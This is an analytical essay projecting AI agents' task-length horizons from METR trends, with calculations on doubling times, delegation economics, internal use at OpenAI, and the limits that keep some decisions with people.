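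OpenAI's researchers used to ask their colleagues many questions about broken experiments and infrastructure. During 2026, fewer of them posted in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. OpenAI links this to agents, which its staff say are very good at troubleshooting. Answering such a question often takes much less than an hour and requires a lot of context, but that context is mostly in code and logs that an agent can read, unlike the conversations and personal preferences that kept Ho from delegating emails.

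Agents succeed more often on short tasks, but short tasks leave less time for explaining and checking the work. Extending the October curve down to one hour gives a success rate of about 64% without help, so explaining and checking would have to take less than 38 minutes in total for delegation to be worthwhile. A six-hour task allows 126 minutes, despite its lower success rate. If explaining and checking take an hour regardless of task length, only the six-hour task is worth delegating.

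People are also finding ways to explain less when they delegate. Codex users can save instructions and connections to other software as a "skill" and reuse it, for example to apply a team's writing standards to every report. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of weekly users who invoked at least one skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March to 26.6% on 11 June. Among users at OpenAI, the share was 96.2%.

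The speed of adoption in OpenAI's less technical departments also suggests that task length wasn't the main obstacle there. In early April, Codex produced about 20% of the text that departments such as legal and recruiting got from OpenAI's products, and within a month it produced about 75%. The length of task that agents can finish probably didn't grow enough in a month to explain this, but OpenAI was running training sessions and collecting regular feedback at the time to get its staff to use Codex.

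## What work would longer horizons bring within reach?

If METR's trend continues, agents will start completing half of month-long software tasks between mid-2027 and the end of 2028. Most paid work probably comes in shorter tasks, so extending the horizon from a week to a month may add few hours of work that agents can do. The longer horizon could still matter a great deal if it let one person supervise far more agents.

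### Counting the doublings

A projection needs a starting horizon, a target and a doubling time:

months needed = months per doubling × log₂(target ÷ starting horizon)

Suppose the 50% horizon was 40 hours in November 2026, based on the one-work-week figure that Faisal relays for GPT-6 Astra. A month of work (167 hours) is 4.2 times as long, or 2.1 doublings away. A year (2,000 hours) is 50 times as long, or 5.6 doublings away. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a month of work in about 7 months (June 2027) and a year of work in about 20 months (July 2028). If it doubles every seven months, the average since 2019, it will reach them in about 14 months (January 2028) and 40 months (March 2030).

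The 80% horizon starts much lower. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours and a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours for a model released in April 2026. The table repeats the calculation starting from 3.1 hours.

| Target at 80% success | Doublings from 3.1 h | Date at 3.6 months per doubling | Date at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day (8 h) | 1.4 | September 2026 | February 2027 |
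| Week (40 h) | 3.7 | May 2027 | June 2028 |
| Month (167 h) | 5.8 | January 2028 | August 2029 |
| Year (2,000 h) | 9.3 | February 2029 | September 2031 |

These dates assume that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon, as it has so far. METR finds very similar trends for the two, and the 50% horizon was about five and a half times the 80% horizon for both GPT-5 and the April model. At that ratio, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about seven hours, so the first date in the table may be slightly early.

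### What the error bands leave out

Malo and colleagues made a more careful projection to estimate when companies might build software they now buy. They drew a straight line through the logarithm of the leading models' horizons, once for models since 2023 and once for models since 2019. They left out models with 50% horizons above 16 hours, then extended each line until it reached a workday, week, month and year.

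At 50% success, the trend line since 2023 reaches week-long tasks in December 2026 and month-long tasks in September 2027. The slower trend line since 2019 reaches them in November 2027 and November 2028. At 80% success, the line since 2023 reaches month-long tasks in September 2028 and year-long tasks in January 2030, while the line since 2019 reaches them in August 2030 and August 2032. These dates are later than most of those in the table, which starts from a single strong model instead of a line through many models.

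To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers drew 10,000 random samples of the models and refitted the line to each. The middle 90% of the resulting dates for a one-month horizon at 50% success run from April 2027 to February 2028. This range reflects how much the date depends on which models are in the data. Malo and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't reflect how much the date depends on METR's tasks, because every sample uses the same ones.

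That second uncertainty is large. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) says that its choice of tasks often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, which moves a projected date by one doubling time. Horizons also depend on the shape of the curve. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to the April model, its 50% horizon would fall from 17.4 to 11.3 hours and its 80% horizon would rise from 3.1 to 6.2 hours. The wait between agents being able to do a task and doing it fairly reliably would then be much shorter.

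The choice of tasks also affects the estimated doubling time. When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Going from a one-week horizon to a one-year horizon takes about 20 months at the first rate and 16 or 17 at the second.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Malo and colleagues also tested their method on earlier data. They fitted the line only to models released before February 2025, then compared it with the eight leading models that METR measured afterwards. All eight had longer horizons than the line predicted, and the median was 3.6 times as long. On a trend that doubles every seven months, that would put the models about 13 months ahead of the prediction, which is more than the full ten-month width of the error band for the forecast month.

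Ajeya Cotra's forecast went wrong faster. On 14 January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and she gave a one-in-five chance to less than about 15 hours and the same chance to more than about 40. On 20 February METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart with a horizon of about 12 hours. Of the 19 tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. By early March Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks in December, and her new guess was a horizon of more than 100 hours.

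If the horizon was 40 hours in November, it was at the upper end of her first forecast and far below her second. Going from 40 hours to 100 takes 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months at the recent rate. Her January forecast therefore seems to have been too low and her March forecast too high, but METR's measurements of such long tasks are too uncertain to confirm this.

A doubling time can also change. Thomas Kwa, in his METR note on the limits of the measure, still stands by the original long-run extrapolation, which put the month-long horizon in 2030. Extrapolating the trend since 2023 puts it more than two years earlier. AI itself could speed up progress further. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a METR investigation that found Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. The investigators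 thought AI was probably the main reason the pace had held.

If every doubling took 3.6 months, agents would go from week-long tasks to year-long tasks in about 20 months. If the first took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, they would need about 16 months; if each took 10% longer, they would need about 26. The difference becomes much larger over more doublings. Kwa points to a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project in which changing this assumption can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

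### What a day, a week and a month would add

Tadepalli's model of AI research uses the length of an agent's horizon to estimate the share of work it can do. The model assumes that an agent can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. Each doubling of the horizon brings 60% of the remaining hours within reach in the central estimate and 30% in the lowest. The table extends both estimates to horizons of a month and a year.

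| Horizon | Work of up to about this length | Hours still in longer tasks, central estimate | Hours still in longer tasks, lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Average tasks in office support, sales and teaching; a simple browser game | 30% | 52% |
| Week | Average tasks in business and finance, management and computing | 4% | 22% |
| Month | A large piece of software, such as an online shop | 0.6% | 11% |
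| Year | A major research study | under 0.1% | 3% |

The office examples come from the survey by Mertens and colleagues, which covers only text-based tasks. If an agent prepares a unit of lessons, for example, the teacher still has to teach it.

OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On the faster trend calculated above, agents would reach 80% success on month-long tasks around then.

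On the central estimate, 96% of the hours are in tasks of a week or less, so a month-long horizon adds almost nothing. On the lowest estimate, it adds 11% of all hours. The work gained from longer horizons therefore depends more on how many long tasks there are than on how fast horizons grow, and nobody has good data on such tasks. Both estimates describe the kinds of tasks METR tests, which are mostly in software.

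The Craft suite, a set of open-source programs, is an example of what agents do with very large projects today. Between 30 September and 7 October 2026, its developers started 12 applications meant to replace products such as Photoshop, Word and AutoCAD. After 12 days of public work, the suite had 2.6 million lines of code, which is years' worth, and at least 61% of the changes credited an AI co-author. But in their own plans, the developers rated the median application only 50% ready for real work, and none was a dependable substitute for the product it was meant to replace.

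Companies may get more from smaller projects. An organisation that uses an image editor only to crop pictures and remove backgrounds needs a tool with just those functions, which a programmer might build in days, while a full editor would take years. In a McKinsey survey that Malo and colleagues cite, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against at least one software purchase because coding agents let it build the tool in-house. The survey didn't measure whether these tools worked.

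### Work that is out of reach for other reasons

Some short tasks can't be delegated to an agent, and even a year-long horizon wouldn't change that. An agent can write up a massage therapist's treatment plan in seconds, but massage therapists spend most of their time on work that AI can't speed up much, because somebody has to be in the room with the client.

Longer horizons alone would not let agents make decisions that people reserve for themselves. The developers of the Craft suite include an instruction file in every application, telling agents to work on their own and to ask a person only about licensing, publishing or secrets. Approving a release takes a person only a few seconds, but the developers kept that decision because a mistake could expose them to a lawsuit or leak a password. People at OpenAI also still set research priorities and decide whether to deploy a system.

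Besides doing calculations, actuaries negotiate contract terms and testify before public agencies. An agent could draft an offer, but the other side wants to deal with someone who can commit the company, and the agent's owner may not know what she would concede until she hears what she would get in return. A public agency that calls an actuary to testify wants a person who will take responsibility for the figures. An agent with a longer horizon could prepare better figures, but the agency still wouldn't accept it as a witness.

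These limits can change. A shop could let an agent approve refunds of up to $50, which would cover most refunds, and refer larger ones to a manager. Such changes depend on law, insurance and what customers will accept, so METR's doubling time does not predict when they will happen.

### Why a longer horizon automates less than it seems to

Kwa argues that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, so a 50% horizon of X hours doesn't mean that people can delegate tasks shorter than X. On METR's curve with b at 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours reaches 98% only on tasks of up to 49 minutes. The median task in the survey by Mertens and colleagues takes 2.75 hours. Doing such tasks with 98% reliability would require a 50% horizon of about 135 hours, which would take another six months to reach at the recent rate or a year at the slower one. The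 figures depend heavily on the curve, but the gap between the 50% and 98% horizons is large on any of them.

Kwa also argues that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation. Suppose an agent needs eight interventions during a week-long project, and each takes the project's owner 15 minutes, for a total of two hours. A new agent with twice the horizon needs only four, but these are for harder mistakes that each take 25 minutes to understand and correct. The owner now spends an hour and 40 minutes, which is only one sixth less.

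Kwa also doubts that a horizon of months or years has a clear meaning. All of METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require them to work with others. A three-year horizon could mean that an agent can replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who gets none. METR has no tasks in which an agent talks to a person over many turns, so its tests can't distinguish between the two.

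Output doesn't have to rise in step with automation either. Suppose research requires equal amounts of two kinds of work, and agents take over all of one. If neither kind can substitute for the other, researchers can at most double their output by moving all their time to the second. In Tadepalli's model, the tasks can partly substitute for each other, and the maximum with unlimited computing power is about six times the old output. A small increase in the share of work agents can do may then have a large effect, but the tasks left to people still limit output.

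### Managing agents like employees

Todd expects a much bigger change once agents can do multi-week tasks. Todd argues that a chatbot makes one person slightly more productive, but an agent that works alone for weeks would be a "digital worker" that people could manage much like an employee. A manager could hire hundreds of them at once. If every AI researcher had ten of them working as engineers, the field's productivity could more than double.

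The argument depends on how much of a manager's time each task takes, not on how many hours of work are in month-long tasks. Suppose a manager works 40 hours a week and spends two hours briefing an agent and checking the result, however long the task is. She can hand over 20 tasks a week. If each is a day's work, her agents do as much as four employees. If each is a week's work, they do as much as 20, and if each is a month's work, as much as 83.

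But if briefing and checking always take a quarter of the time a person would need for the task, her agents do the work of four employees, however long the tasks are. Real work probably falls between these two cases. Todd's digital workers seem most likely to appear first in software, where automatic tests make checking quick. Somebody would still need to find out which of their projects had failed.

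Managers can often leave an employee alone for a month because she knows the company, asks when she is unsure and will have to live with the consequences of her work. The same may not be true of an agent. A longer horizon shows that an agent can complete longer tasks when they are self-contained, but it is weaker evidence that the agent would notice and speak up if a project no longer made sense.

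### Whether the trend will carry over to paid work

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections with data on how OpenAI and Google use agents internally. Converting the best models' scores on a general index of AI capabilities into METR's time horizons gave Naam an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September. That was 133 times the estimate from OpenAI's data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the estimate from Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections implied.

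The 26.7 hours look too high. If the 80% horizon was 3.1 hours in April and doubled every 3.6 months, it would have been about eight hours in September. That is still 40 times OpenAI's figure of 12 minutes, close to the 33 times that Naam finds when comparing the same models. The 12 minutes are plausible, since extending the success rates OpenAI reported for October down METR's curve gives an 80% horizon of about 17 minutes. But OpenAI counts a task as a success only if nobody had to step in, and some of the tasks its researchers tried may have been impossible for anyone.

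Even if the 12-minute horizon doubled as fast as METR's, agents would need 19 months to reach a full day of work at 80% success. At seven months per doubling, they would need about three years. Someone planning which work to delegate next year should probably start from figures like these, but use METR's for well-specified software tasks.

Training may be one reason for the gap, because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the result immediately. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where it is harder to apply. Long tasks add to the difficulty, because in the time it takes to attempt one month-long task, an agent could attempt many one-hour tasks and get a result from each. Agents work faster than people, but they would still have to wait to see whether a business plan succeeded in the market. Todd shares this worry and thinks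 progress could stall at some task length, leaving people with very clever assistants instead of autonomous workers.

The best evidence against a stall comes from METR's first study. Its researchers rated how messy each task was, or how much it resembled real work with unclear goals or changing conditions. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. That suggests agents will handle paid work of a given length some number of doublings after they handle tests of that length. But none of those tasks was as messy as original research, and the slow growth that Naam reports from inside OpenAI is evidence for a stall.

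### What agents cost compared with wages

An agent that can do a month of work is useful only if it costs less than a person doing the same work. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that some used up to $23,000. At $150 an hour, which METR once paid experienced programmers, $2,400 buys 16 hours of a person's work and $23,000 buys nearly four weeks. Few employers would pay that much per day to speed up one ordinary office worker. But OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own agents, and its researchers' time is presumably worth far more than $150 an hour.

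The price of a given level of AI ability is falling fast. The cheapest way to solve at least 60% of the tasks on Aider, a coding test, cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 in August 2025, a 39-fold drop in eight months. Tadepalli uses a more modest estimate, based on graduate-level science questions, that the computing needed for a given score falls about threefold a year. The value of the median OpenAI researcher's use roughly quadrupled between mid-August and October. People seem to respond to better agents by running more of them on harder tasks, so spending can rise even as each old task gets cheaper.

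Suppose a month-long task takes an employee 167 hours at $50 an hour, or $8,350. Suppose also that an agent's attempt costs $2,000, checking it takes the employee 20 hours ($1,000), and the employee does the whole task by hand if the agent fails. Delegating then saves money on average if the agent succeeds more than 36% of the time. The saving is 14% at a 50% success rate and 44% at 80%. If the agent's price fell to $200, a success rate of just over 14% would be enough. But if checking took 60 hours, the agent would need to succeed 38% of the time even at the lower price.
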